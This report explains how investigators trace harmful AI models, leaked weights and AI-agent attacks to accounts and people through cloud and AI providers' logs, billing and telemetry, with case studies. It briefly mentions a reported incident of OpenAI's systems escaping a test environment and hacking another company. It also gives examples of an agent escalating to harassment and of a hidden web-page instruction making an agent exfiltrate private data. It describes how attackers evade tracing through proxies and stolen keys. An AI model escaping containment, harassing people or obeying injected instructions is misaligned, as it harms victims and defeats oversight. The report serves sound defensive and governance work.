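# Tracing harmful AI models and AI misuse to their source through cloud records

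## What has to be traced, and the chain of evidence

Tracing, also called attribution, means establishing after an incident which account is behind an AI model or an AI-enabled attack, and then which person or organisation is behind that account. Investigators start from an artifact, such as a model file on a download site, a piece of malware, or the log of a break-in. They can seldom identify anyone from the artifact alone. But training a large model, or running one for many users, takes more processors than most people own, so developers tend to rent them, and the rental company has to know whom to bill. Its records may connect the artifact to a customer.

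A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the file containing them can run or alter the model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and is usually far cheaper than training the original. A training job is a single run of a training program, with a start, an end and someone paying for it.

The two kinds of company that matter most are compute providers and model providers. A compute provider, such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure, rents out processors, storage and networking on which customers run their own software. A model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, hosts a model and lets customers send requests to it. One company can be both. With either kind of provider, customers have an account, which the provider uses to bill them and log what they do. Their software accesses the account with a secret string called an API key,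 and anyone who obtains the key can act under that account.

### Three cases

The first case is a harmful model posted anonymously. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models, whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training. It also counted 8,164 compressed copies. All were from between January 2024 and early March 2026. The paper found at least 1,055 makers and at least 1,011 repackagers, who publish the compressed copies. Only 24% of the makers also repackaged, so the account offering a model often belongs to someone who had no part in making it. Most makers (61%) had published just one such model, so an investigator has little other activity to compare it with.

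In the second case a company loses control of its weights. Meta intended its LLaMA model for approved researchers in 2023, but the full model was online within days, according to a letter from two US senators summarised in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. The Decoder reported that an anonymous user had posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and people spent some days guessing where the model, "Miqu", had come from. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. VentureBeat quotes him describing the copy as quantised (compressed by storing the numbers less precisely) and watermarked. Mensch did not say in his statement whether the watermark had identified the employee.

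The third case is an attack by AI agents, programs in which a model plans a task and carries it out through tools such as a browser or a command line. The operator may be a criminal, a state, or a company that intended no attack. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI said that its own systems had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company (Matt O'Brien, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, Associated Press, 2026).

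### The links of the chain

In all three cases, the same five links connect the artifact to the culprit, and each link involves a different question and a different kind of evidence.

| Link | Question | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact to model or service | Which model is this, or whose model drove the attack? | Tests on weights and outputs; traces in malware and network logs |
| Model or service to job or session | Which training job made the file, or which session issued the commands? | Timing, storage and request records |
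| Job or session to account | Which customer's account ran it? | The provider's account-linked logs and bills |
| Account to person | Who was actually using the account? | Identity and payment details, IP addresses, seized devices |
| Person to responsibility | Does that person or organisation answer for the harm? | Intent, instructions, contracts, the law that applies |

At the first link, an investigator can easily mistake the developer of the original model for the developer of the retrained one. Miqu was a retrained version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, according to The Decoder. Mistral did the retraining, and an employee of one of its customers leaked the model. A test on the weights could have correctly identified the file as a descendant of Llama 2, but an investigator who stopped there would have wrongly focused on Meta.

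For attacks, the second link is usually the hard one, because no single party holds both halves of the evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the victim sees the intruder's actions and the addresses they came from, while the model provider sees requests and the accounts that sent them, but not what the agent went on to do in the outside world. Neither can match an attack to an account on its own. Investigators can do it by combining platform records, infrastructure logs, payment trails and legal process. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for individual incidents, but they argue that each one needs its own investigation across several organisations, and agents can cause incidents faster than people can reconstruct them.

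Once investigators have found the right job or session, they can normally identify the account, since providers bill by account. This assumes an honest provider. The tracing method Chocron and colleagues propose depends on the provider preserving the link between session and account and not colluding with the customer.

Linking the account to a person is much less certain. In April 2026, a handful of people in a private Discord chat reportedly gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model, on the day the company announced it, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor (Bloomberg, cited in Fortune, 2026). If the group used the contractor's credentials, the access log would lead to the contractor, and only further evidence could show who else had used them. Stolen API keys make this problem worse, because the account holder is then a victim too.

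The last link is partly a legal judgement, which cannot be settled from logs. Chocron and colleagues distinguish operators who deploy an agent to cause harm from those whose agent causes harm they never wanted. In one of their examples, an agent told to reduce customer cancellations finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. In another, a browsing agent meets a hidden instruction on a web page and starts sending out private data. Tracing would lead to the operator's account in both examples, but a court or regulator would presumably treat these operators differently from someone who had set out to steal the data.

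Several organisations can also share responsibility for one system. The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, which supplies an AI system, from the deployer, which puts it to use ("provider" here is a legal role, separate from the compute and model providers above). *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) applied these roles to 9,001 recorded AI incidents, using two language models to label each organisation's part. Agreement between the two models, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was between 0.86 and 0.92 for providers, but only between 0.66 and 0.84 for deployers. Even with published accounts of an incident, deployers were harder to label consistently than providers. A person who uses an AI system privately is not a deployer under the Act, so the case against a lone offender has to rest on other law.

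A conclusion about a person can be no more certain than the weakest link in the chain of evidence, and it is usually less certain. Suppose an investigator is 90% confident in each of the first four links, given that the earlier ones hold. Confidence in all four together is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. If confidence in one link falls to 50% and the others stay at 90%, the total drops to about 36%. Even if the other three were certain, the total could not exceed 50%. Real investigations rarely produce such exact figures, but the same reasoning applies, so a near-perfect match between two sets of weights does not make a guess about who was using a shared login any more reliable.

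Evidence from outside the chain can sometimes bypass its weak links. Mensch linked the file directly to a customer's employee without any public account of jobs or logs, so the public had only Mistral's word for it.

### Where the proposal comes from

The idea that cloud companies should help with this work comes in large part from a few AI governance papers published in 2023 and 2024. One of them, *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), sets out an incident-response plan for AI developers, modelled on cybersecurity practice. Nearly all of the plan concerns models that the developer still controls, where the company can block a user, filter outputs or shut the model down. The paper acknowledges that these measures are largely unenforceable once the weights are public, so an appendix lists what compute providers could offer, including "post-incident attribution". The questions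 to be answered are similar to those in the chain above: who rented the compute, who developed the base model, whether the model derives from another, whether someone stole it, and who is liable.

The argument rests on O'Brien and colleagues' claim that most AI deployments, particularly large ones, run on clusters belonging to cloud companies. They reason that serving many users takes a lot of hardware, big models need memory spread over many chips, and data centres sell computation most cheaply. They compare this to websites that sell illegal drugs, where the authorities get the servers switched off even though the operators often stay anonymous. The comparison works better for shutdown than for attribution, since the authorities don't need to know who runs a server to have it switched off. O'Brien and colleagues also say that tracing an incident to the right compute provider still needed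 development, and that hard cases might call for more intrusive mechanisms.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) made the idea part of a larger scheme in which compute providers would secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules. The records would give governments a general view of AI development, link customers to real-world actors, and enable "post-incident attributions and forensics". Attribution here means finding the parties responsible, and forensics means finding the origin of a fault.

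Heim and colleagues argue for legislation because developers who break the law may not keep adequate records, so somebody else has to, much as banks and telephone companies must. They rate record keeping as highly feasible because providers already collect much of the information for billing and managing their hardware. That seems right, but it shows only that records can exist, not that they would connect a particular file to a particular job. Heim and colleagues also exclude services that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, so their scheme fits the anonymous model and the leaked weights better than it fits an attack through a model provider's service.

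### Models that need little compute

Both papers are mainly about the most capable models, which need very large amounts of computing power. So is *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), which proposes that compute providers identify and verify customers whose use passes a threshold, and keep records partly "to aid in investigations". Egan and Heim suggest a threshold of about the computation used to train GPT-4, which they say cost an estimated $50 million. They admit that the scheme would not capture every model that malicious actors develop or use. Some less advanced models already raised concerns about biochemical weapons or made targeted cyberattacks easier, without massive computation. They argue that lowering the threshold to catch all such models would burden the industry and gather too much information to be useful.

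Harmful models can fall far below that threshold. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making images of identifiable people, mostly on the sharing site Civitai. Of about 2,000 examined more closely, 96% targeted women. Someone with a good home computer could make one from as few as 20 images in about 15 minutes, using 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. Models with their safety training removed are often small as well. Of those that 10a Labs catalogued, 41% had between 3 and 8 billion parameters (individual weights), the range that runs most easily on consumer graphics cards and laptops.

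Tracing, though, depends heavily on whether the maker rented the hardware. A small job on a rented processor falls below any such threshold, so the provider may have checked the customer's identity only lightly, but it still has account and billing records. A job on a home computer leaves no records with a compute provider, so the investigator has only the account that uploaded the file, the file itself and whatever is on the suspect's own machine. Chocron and colleagues face the same limit in the attack case, and exclude agents whose models run entirely on the operator's own hardware.

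### What tracing is for

Live monitoring and tracing can use the same logs, but they require different work from a provider. Monitoring means examining customers' activity as it happens, to catch or stop a violation. Tracing starts from a known incident and works backwards. Heim and colleagues draw a similar distinction between record keeping, which requires no active processing by the provider, and verification, which does. They suggest that in many cases a provider could hold records internally and hand them over only under existing legal authority, such as a warrant. This intrudes less on customers who have done nothing wrong, but someone has to decide which records to keep before anyone knows which incident will matter.

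How far investigators must trace the chain depends on their goal. Identifying the account may be enough to stop further harm, because the model provider can then warn the operator, slow the agent down or suspend it without establishing who was using the account. This helps less when a file is already circulating. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 repackaged copies for every original, and copies under other accounts and on other sites remain available after the first upload is removed. Finding the maker might at least prevent them from producing another model.

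Liability and prosecution require the whole chain of evidence, and criminal courts require stronger proof than civil ones. Deterrence is the most speculative aim. It works only on people who expect investigators to find them. Someone who fine-tunes a model at home and posts it under a throwaway name has less reason to expect that than a company with a cloud contract.

Tracing can also clear people. An account holder whose API key was stolen has an interest in showing that the requests came from somewhere else, and a company may need to show that there was no new incident. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Mistral denied that hackers had breached it again, while code then on sale closely resembled material from a leak in May. If the material on sale matches what leaked in May, there may be no second intruder to look for, and no reason to suspect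 the employees who have gained access since. The same question of whether there was a new breach arises with model weights.

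## The records that cloud and AI providers hold

Cloud companies keep records mainly to send bills, fix faults and stop fraud, so investigators have to work with records made for those purposes. Providers create some records for their own use, whether or not the customer wants them. Other records are a service that the customer chooses to switch on and often pays for, which a customer planning to do harm has no reason to do.

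Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google describe the logs they offer customers at length but say much less about the records they keep for themselves. According to Heim and colleagues, no major provider has disclosed exactly how it allocates, measures and invoices usage, although each must have accurate internal systems for doing so. So even if a customer switches a log off, the provider may still know something about the activity.

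### Sign-up and payment records

Every provider creates these records, and customers can't switch them off. Heim and colleagues looked at the privacy policies of six compute providers, large and small. The details these providers collect include names, email addresses, phone numbers, government identity documents, card and bank details, and tax identifiers. They also record each customer's IP addresses, time zone, device type and device language.

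These records prove that somebody entered the details and that a payment went through, but customers can fake many of the details. Billing records, which list the hardware the customer requested and the hours of use, are much harder to falsify because the provider has to assign a rented processor before the customer can use it.

Model providers hold similar records. OpenAI distinguishes "system data" (account information, billing and usage statistics) from "customer content", such as prompts and responses. A customer may be able to stop OpenAI from keeping the content, but OpenAI still keeps the account and billing records.

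### Audit logs

An audit log is a provider's record of who did what to an account's resources, and when. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* describes several kinds, including Admin Activity logs, which cover changes to resources, such as creating a virtual machine (a rented computer that runs as software on the provider's hardware) or changing who has permission to use something. Google always writes these logs, and customers can't disable them. An entry normally includes the email address of the account that made the change and the IP address it came from. If someone rented machines on Google's cloud to train a harmful model, the logs should have an entry for the creation of each machine.

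Cloud logs contain much less information about who read a file. Google's Data Access logs cover reading and changing stored data, but they are off by default for everything except BigQuery, a database service, because they can become very large. With the default settings, an investigator could find out who gave an outsider permission to open a folder of weights, but not whether the outsider opened it. Google also writes no audit logs for resources that anyone can open without logging in, which it says protects users' identities. If a company accidentally made its weights public, the audit logs would therefore not show who copied them.

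AWS makes a similar distinction in CloudTrail, its audit service. Customers set up "trails", which by default record management events, such as creating networks and signing in to the account, according to AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*. Trails leave out data events unless the customer adds them, at extra cost. AWS's *Logging data events* lists reading, uploading and deleting stored files among these events, along with activity on models in Bedrock, its AI model service. Customers can also restrict a trail to certain files or to uploads alone, so a trail may not record the download under investigation.

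A log entry shows that someone used particular credentials to make a request at a particular time, but not who that person was. The recorded IP address may not be theirs either. When a request comes from a virtual machine with its own public address, Google Cloud records the machine's address, not that of the person controlling it. The investigator then needs the records of whoever rented the machine.

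### Network and storage logs

Network flow records summarise traffic between two addresses without its content. The fields listed in AWS's *Flow log records* include the account that owns the connection, the source and destination addresses, the number of packets and bytes, and the start and end times. A record covers up to ten minutes of traffic by default, and a minute or less on some types of machine. The customer has to create the log, and AWS delivers the records only on a best-effort basis. Customers must also enable Google's equivalent, according to Google Cloud's *Configure VPC Flow Logs*. It records only a sample of packets, according to Google Cloud's *VPC Flow Logs*, so it may miss a short connection.

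The byte count in a flow log could be useful when weights leak. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If that much data left a company's network the day before a file of the same size appeared online, the transfer would be worth investigating. But a video archive could produce the same record, and a thief who first compressed the weights to half a byte per parameter would need to send only 35 gigabytes. If there is no flow log, investigators may still be able to check the total amount of data transferred, because providers meter the data going in and out of their clusters and sometimes bill for it.

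Storage access logs are more specific. They record requests to a "bucket", a container for stored files. AWS's *Log format in CloudWatch Logs* lists fields for the bucket, its owner, the time of the request and the requester's apparent IP address. The customer has to turn this logging on, and for the next hour or so AWS may record some requests and miss others. Even after that, AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* warns that a record may arrive late, twice or never. An entry is therefore good evidence that someone requested a file, but a missing entry is weaker evidence that nobody did, which makes it harder for a company to show that it has had no new breach.

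### Scheduler and processor records

A compute provider's scheduling software takes requests from customers, assigns them machines and tracks who has which machine. An investigator can learn from its records how many processors an account held, for how long, and whether the processors were connected closely enough to work on one job.

Providers also collect telemetry, meaning automatic readings from the hardware. Heim and colleagues found that providers gather data on power use and traffic between machines to keep their clusters working properly, and that some gather readings from individual processors. They based this partly on six interviews with providers between October 2023 and February 2024, so practice at any one company may differ. Processor readings are harder to get from "bare metal" machines, where the customer controls all the software, although the provider still controls the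 network.

Telemetry shows how hard the processors were working. It doesn't show what was in the training data, or whether the finished model was dangerous.

### Model providers' logs

A model provider can have the most revealing records because it receives the users' instructions. By default, OpenAI logs prompts, responses and the outputs of its automated classifiers for nearly all its API services, and normally keeps these logs for up to 30 days. When customers fine-tune OpenAI's models on its servers, the files and jobs stay there until the customer deletes them. This makes a harmful fine-tune easier to examine on a hosted service than on rented processors.

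The logs connect a request to the account whose API key came with it. They can show that someone asked a model to write code for breaking into a particular company, but not whether the code worked, because, as Chocron and colleagues pointed out, only the victim sees that.

Sometimes the company that made the model doesn't have the logs. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that Anthropic handles the data when customers use Claude directly or through Microsoft Foundry. The cloud provider handles it on Amazon Bedrock and on one of the two versions of Claude offered through Google Cloud. An investigator who knows that an attacker used Claude may therefore still ask the wrong company for the prompts.

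The table below sets out what each type of record could contribute to the three cases.

| Record | On by default? | Harmful model posted anonymously | Leaked weights | Attack by AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up and payment | Yes | Who rented the processors or opened the uploading account | Which customers had authorised access | Who opened the model account or rented the servers |
| Audit log | Usually for changes, seldom for reads | Who started the machines | Who changed permissions and, if logged, who read the file | Who set up the servers and their permissions |
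| Network flow | No | An upload to the sharing site | A large outgoing transfer | Connections to the victim |
| Storage access | No | When the training job saved its files | Who requested the weights, and from what address | Where stolen data went |
| Scheduler and telemetry | Scheduler yes, processor readings vary | Whether a job of the right size ran | Little, unless the thief also ran the model on rented processors | Whether the attacker ran a model on rented processors |
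| Requests and outputs | Usually | A fine-tuning job on a hosted service | Little | The instructions and the model's replies |

### Working out what a job was

Compute providers don't normally read customers' code, so they have to infer what a job was, which Heim and colleagues call workload classification. The crudest method uses only billing records. A customer who rents tens of thousands of AI processors with fast connections between them is probably training a large model. More precise methods use telemetry. During large-scale training, the processors tend to work at a steady rate, exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. During inference, when a finished model answers users' requests, the load usually varies with demand.

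Software can learn these patterns from examples. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing ten kinds of AI model, using a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. They doubt that the classifiers would be as accurate in a working data centre, because researchers ran most of the jobs themselves on a small range of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

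Newer work has covered more hardware with simpler readings. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings from Nvidia processors, a second apart, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They ran about 1,400 jobs on nine processor models, with at most eight processors per machine. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, without access to code, data or weights. It worked less well when customers disguised their training as something else.

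The false-positive rate was 3.06%, so the classifier would wrongly label about 3,060 of every 100,000 non-training jobs as training. A classifier trained on one data-centre processor consistently scored above 90% on other data-centre models, but one trained on a consumer graphics card often scored below 50% on them.

Rahman and Tajdari's readings come from Nvidia's counters, which an operator who controls the machine might tamper with. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead measured the processor's electrical activity with a probe. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) proposes timing and memory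 tests that also don't rely on the manufacturer's counters.

All these methods were developed for checking how people use processors, and they help with tracing only if somebody took readings while the job was running and kept them. Classification also provides only limited information about a job. Rahman and Tajdari's training examples included ordinary fine-tuning jobs, and a job that teaches a model to answer customer complaints could easily produce the same readings as one that removes its safety training.

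### The size of a training job

Providers can also estimate how much computation a customer used, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. The simple method multiplies the processors' peak speed by the hours of use and an assumed level of utilisation. The more precise method uses measurements, such as counts of the instructions each chip carried out. Both methods give an upper limit for any one job, because the customer may have run several jobs or left processors idle.

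An investigator can compare this with the computation that a particular model would have needed. A common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training data, counted again each time the model goes through them. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The rule applies to models that use all their parameters for every token. Some models use only a fraction of them and need correspondingly less computation.

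Suppose someone fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on 50 million tokens of harmful text:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10⁷) = 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations

A processor sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take 52,500 seconds, or about 15 hours. But 140 gigabytes of weights would not fit in the 80-gigabyte memory of an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre processor, so the customer would probably spread the job over several. Eight processors sharing the work perfectly would take less than two hours. An 8-billion-parameter model, at the upper end of the most common size range in 10a Labs' catalogue, would need about an hour and 40 minutes on a single processor.

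Compare that with a run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which developers had to report training runs to the US government under an executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025. At the same speed:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 69 million processor-hours

That is nearly five million times as much work as the fine-tune. It would take 60,000 processors about 48 days. Heim and colleagues estimate 90 days for the same number of H100s because their figures imply about half the sustained speed.

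Very few customers can rent 60,000 processors at once, so a provider could use billing records alone to narrow a job like this to a short list of customers, and would hardly need a classifier to notice it. A developer could try to split the run among several providers so that no one company saw the total. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest tracking how fast customers use computation as well as how much they use.

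A harmful fine-tune that used eight processors for two hours would look like any other small job in billing records. Investigators can still use those records to rule out customers who rented too little computing power to have done the work. To choose among the rest, they need other evidence, such as the timing of the job or files left in storage.

### What providers cannot see

Most compute providers could technically look inside many of their customers' machines, but their terms forbid it. Heim and colleagues report that providers don't access customer data without permission unless access is needed to keep the cluster running or required by law. A court order can therefore compel access to data that still exist, but it can't recover a training script that the customer deleted and the provider never copied.

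Confidential computing is a more serious obstacle because it hides code and data even from the company that owns the machine, using a protected area inside the processor called a trusted execution environment. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Nvidia's H100 and data-centre chips from AMD and Intel already had this feature, and that compute providers were increasingly offering it. They saw it as a way to protect customers from governments, since a provider can't be forced to hand over data it can't read. The provider would still have its bills and scheduler records, and outside measurements of electricity use might still indicate what kind of job was running.

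A customer could also use the same technology to prove that a job had or hadn't used a certain dataset, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues cautioned that such methods were not yet fully tested in commercial use. The methods also depend on the customer's cooperation, so they would be more useful for clearing an honest company than for catching an anonymous one.

Investigators have no log to examine if the customer never switched one on. Where a customer did have logging, someone may have changed the settings before the incident, and that change can be evidence. AWS counts setting up a log as a management event, and its sample record includes the name of the user who started a log. Investigators would presumably look closely at an entry showing that someone switched off a log shortly before a theft.

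Model providers may also agree to keep no content. OpenAI can approve customers for Zero Data Retention, which excludes their prompts and responses from its abuse-monitoring logs. An investigator could still learn which account was active and how much it used the service, but not the content of its requests. The account may belong to a business with thousands of its own users, in which case only the business might know which user sent a request.

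AI companies have been arguing over whether their most capable models should be available on these terms. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs for at least 30 days for two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on every platform that offered them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic called this essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. On Amazon Bedrock, customers have to agree to retention and to sharing data with the model's maker before they can use certain models, and AWS gives Fable 5 as an example.

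OpenAI took a different approach in August. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing, which automatically looks for patterns across a customer's requests. The content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of an alert, but not the conversation behind it. Anthropic then moved in the same direction. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the company was backing away from its data retention rule after complaints from business customers. Anthropic still requires safeguards that work over a stored window of usage data for its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but is phasing in a system that lets business customers hold the data themselves.

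Under these arrangements the prompts may still exist, but only the customer would have them. This can work if the customer is a bank whose employee misused its account, because the bank will probably want to help. If the customer is the attacker, the suspect controls the best evidence. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for particular models when it needs to investigate a severe risk, and then keep and review content that its classifiers flag. But its policy is to notify the affected customer in writing beforehand, which gives a guilty customer time to stop.

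## From an AI-enabled attack to the account that ran it

Investigators of an AI-enabled attack usually begin with the victim's logs, which show what the intruder did but not whose account ran the attack. To find the account, they need a cloud or AI company whose records link an address, time or text from those logs to a customer.

### Matching the victim's logs to a provider's

Suppose a victim's log shows commands arriving from a rented server. Hosting companies reassign addresses, so the investigator asks the company that owns the server's address which customer had it at that moment. If an AI agent was running on the server, the server was probably also sending requests to a model. An agent repeatedly sends the model a description of the situation, receives a command, runs it, and sends back the result. A model provider that knows the server's address and the times of the commands can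 search its logs for requests that alternate with those commands, then identify the account that made them.

If the address is missing, timing can still narrow the search. Suppose 100,000 accounts were active that day, and an innocent account had a 10% chance of sending a request during any particular burst of the attack. About 10,000 innocent accounts would match one burst, but only about one would match all of five bursts:

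100,000 × 0.1⁵ = 1

This assumes that the matches are independent, which is often false. A business that sends requests day and night would match every burst. Flow records that cover ten minutes at a time also can't separate bursts a minute apart. The text of the requests is better evidence. If a request contains the name of one of the victim's internal servers, hardly anyone except the attacker and the victim's own staff could have sent it.

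A provider can miss an incident even when it has all the text. Anthropic searched its own testing records for security incidents involving its models. The first search, which relied on AI agents, missed a set of transcripts that included an incident from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, looking for signs of internet access such as public IP addresses.

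Attackers can also hide their addresses. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Wiz tracked in October and November 2026. Almost every request came through a different home or internet-provider address, and one target received requests from more than 220 addresses. The attacker was using commercial proxy services, which pass traffic through other people's connections, so the households at those addresses probably had nothing to do with the attack. An investigator would need the proxy company's customer records to trace the attacker further.

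### Tool signatures

Wiz could still link the attacks to each other. The attacker's software used a distinctive build of boto3, a programming library for AWS, and the attacks came through some of the same proxies. The software also numbered its tasks, and the numbers kept rising from one victim to the next. If one victim's logs stop at task 4,100 and another's start at 4,101 a minute later, the same installation was probably attacking both. Using these and other signals, McCarthy and Ramati tied the campaign to more than a dozen organisations, at varying levels of confidence. They named the group of related attacks ARTEX-Harvester, but did not identify the account behind it.

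Knowing which tool an attacker used is much less helpful. ARTEX, the AI attack software behind much of this activity, is open source and has hundreds of modified versions. McCarthy and Ramati warn against treating all ARTEX attacks as one campaign, because unrelated people use it.

The same caution applies to CyberStrikeAI, a similar platform that anyone can install on their own server. Elastic's *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* reconstructs a CyberStrikeAI intrusion from CloudTrail, the AWS audit log. The activity involved eight AWS identities in four accounts over 16 days. At one point the attacker made 56 calls in 141 milliseconds. That is too fast for a person typing but not for an ordinary script, so the speed is evidence of automation but not necessarily of AI.

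Elastic could use CloudTrail to work out which credentials the intruder used, when, and for what. But an intruder in a victim's cloud normally acts under the victim's identities, so investigators can follow them closely through the victim's systems without learning who they are. In another AI-assisted AWS intrusion, which Sysdig investigated, the attacker used a compromised user account, and the victim had left access keys in public storage. In its summary of its own case, Elastic promises the CloudTrail record, technical indicators and two detection rules, but does not mention an operator.

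Microsoft traced a different CyberStrikeAI attack, on an internet service provider, as far as a server (Maniath and Jasmin, *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems*, 1 December 2026). The attacker was querying subscriber records about seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP's Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026). The compromised machines were communicating with an outside address that hosted a CyberStrikeAI control panel at the time. Whoever rents out that address should have a record of the customer, but Microsoft did not name the operator or connect the attack to any group it tracks.

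The same server later ran a modified copy of ARTEX, but Microsoft says that this alone doesn't connect the attack to other ARTEX attacks. Microsoft also found seven more intrusions, at organisations including a government body and a national rail operator. They had similar task labels and a similar style of command, but Microsoft couldn't tie them to one control panel, operator or campaign. That caution seems right, since agents built on the same software would presumably write similar commands whoever ran them. A running count like the one Wiz found is stronger evidence, because two separate installations would normally keep separate counts.

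### Keys and prompts inside malware

Some malware contacts a hosted model while running. This requires an API key, which the malware's author often writes into the program. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, in *LABScon25 Replay*, describe how SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, searched for these keys in 2025. Each provider's keys follow a recognisable pattern, and OpenAI's contain a fixed piece of encoded text. The researchers checked a year's worth of files on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking, and found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys.

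However, a key in a file is poor evidence of a crime. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* reports that most of the files were harmless, and Cybersecurity News attributes these to developers' mistakes. To find the malicious ones, the researchers focused on files with several keys, since an attacker may include spares in case one stops working. They also searched for prompts, which the malware's author has to include too, and used a language model to score how malicious each one was.

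The search turned up MalTerminal, a Windows program that used OpenAI's GPT-4 and that The Hacker News (2025) calls the earliest known malware with a language model built into its workings. The program contacted an OpenAI address that went out of service in late 2023, so it must date from before then, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using GPT-4 to build a virtual assistant*. There was no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack, and it may have been a demonstration or a tool for testing defences.

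Only the company that issued an API key can look up the account behind it. In MalTerminal's case, that would be OpenAI. In 2025 it might still have had the account and billing records, but probably not prompts from 2023, because it usually keeps prompts for no more than 30 days.

The requests from this kind of malware come from the infected machines, so the IP addresses in the provider's request log mostly belong to victims. The provider could use them to warn those victims, but the attacker's address is more likely to be in the sign-up and login records. Security Affairs points out that cancelling the key can disable the malware. Cancelling it would also stop requests that might have revealed more victims, so investigators may want a record of the traffic first.

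The attacker may also have stolen the key. Microsoft (2026) describes attacks on AI gateways such as LiteLLM, which pass requests from a company's software to model providers and may hold the company's API keys. If an attacker puts one of those keys into malware, investigators who trace it will reach the company it was stolen from. They then have to start again with that company's logs to find out how the key was stolen.

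Sometimes the company with the records made neither the model the malware used nor the system it targeted. One example is LAMEHUG, malware that posed as an image generator and that Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro attribute to the Russian state hacking group APT28. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* shows that LAMEHUG used Hugging Face's API, so Hugging Face might have had request and account records for it.

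A connection to an AI company doesn't prove that a model took part in the attack. Akamai mentions SesameOp, malware that its operators controlled through OpenAI's API, and describes a newer program that hid its traffic among requests to an AI service. The account used to control SesameOp would still be worth tracing, but investigators would look for messages between the operators and the malware, and might find no prompts asking for help with an attack.

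### Session logs on the attacker's machine

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex leave logs on the machine where they run. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco Talos, a security research group, collected many of these logs after hackers accidentally exposed them online. A full session log contains both the user's instructions and the commands the agent ran, so it combines evidence that the model provider and the victim would otherwise hold separately.

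In 2026, the security company OpenAnalysis, which publishes its research as OALABS, recovered an unusually complete set of an attacker's files. According to OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the attacker had taken over a server belonging to a friend of the researchers, and the friend copied the files before cleaning the machine. They included working copies of Claude Code and Codex, more than 1,000 sessions, and records of break-ins at 14 or more companies. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* attributes the discovery to the attacker's decision to run the agents on someone else's server.

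The Claude account would have led investigators to the wrong person. File timestamps showed that Claude had been in use for months before it reached this server, so the attacker had copied an existing installation. The researchers put the sessions in order and found that the installation had belonged to a software developer who was using it to design websites. Someone broke into the developer's server on 2 February 2026. Two weeks later the attacker copied the whole server to another one at the hosting company Vultr, and from then on the attacker and the developer were using the same instance of Claude. If Anthropic had looked only at the account, it would presumably have attributed the attacker's requests to the developer, at least until it noticed that the requests were coming from two places.

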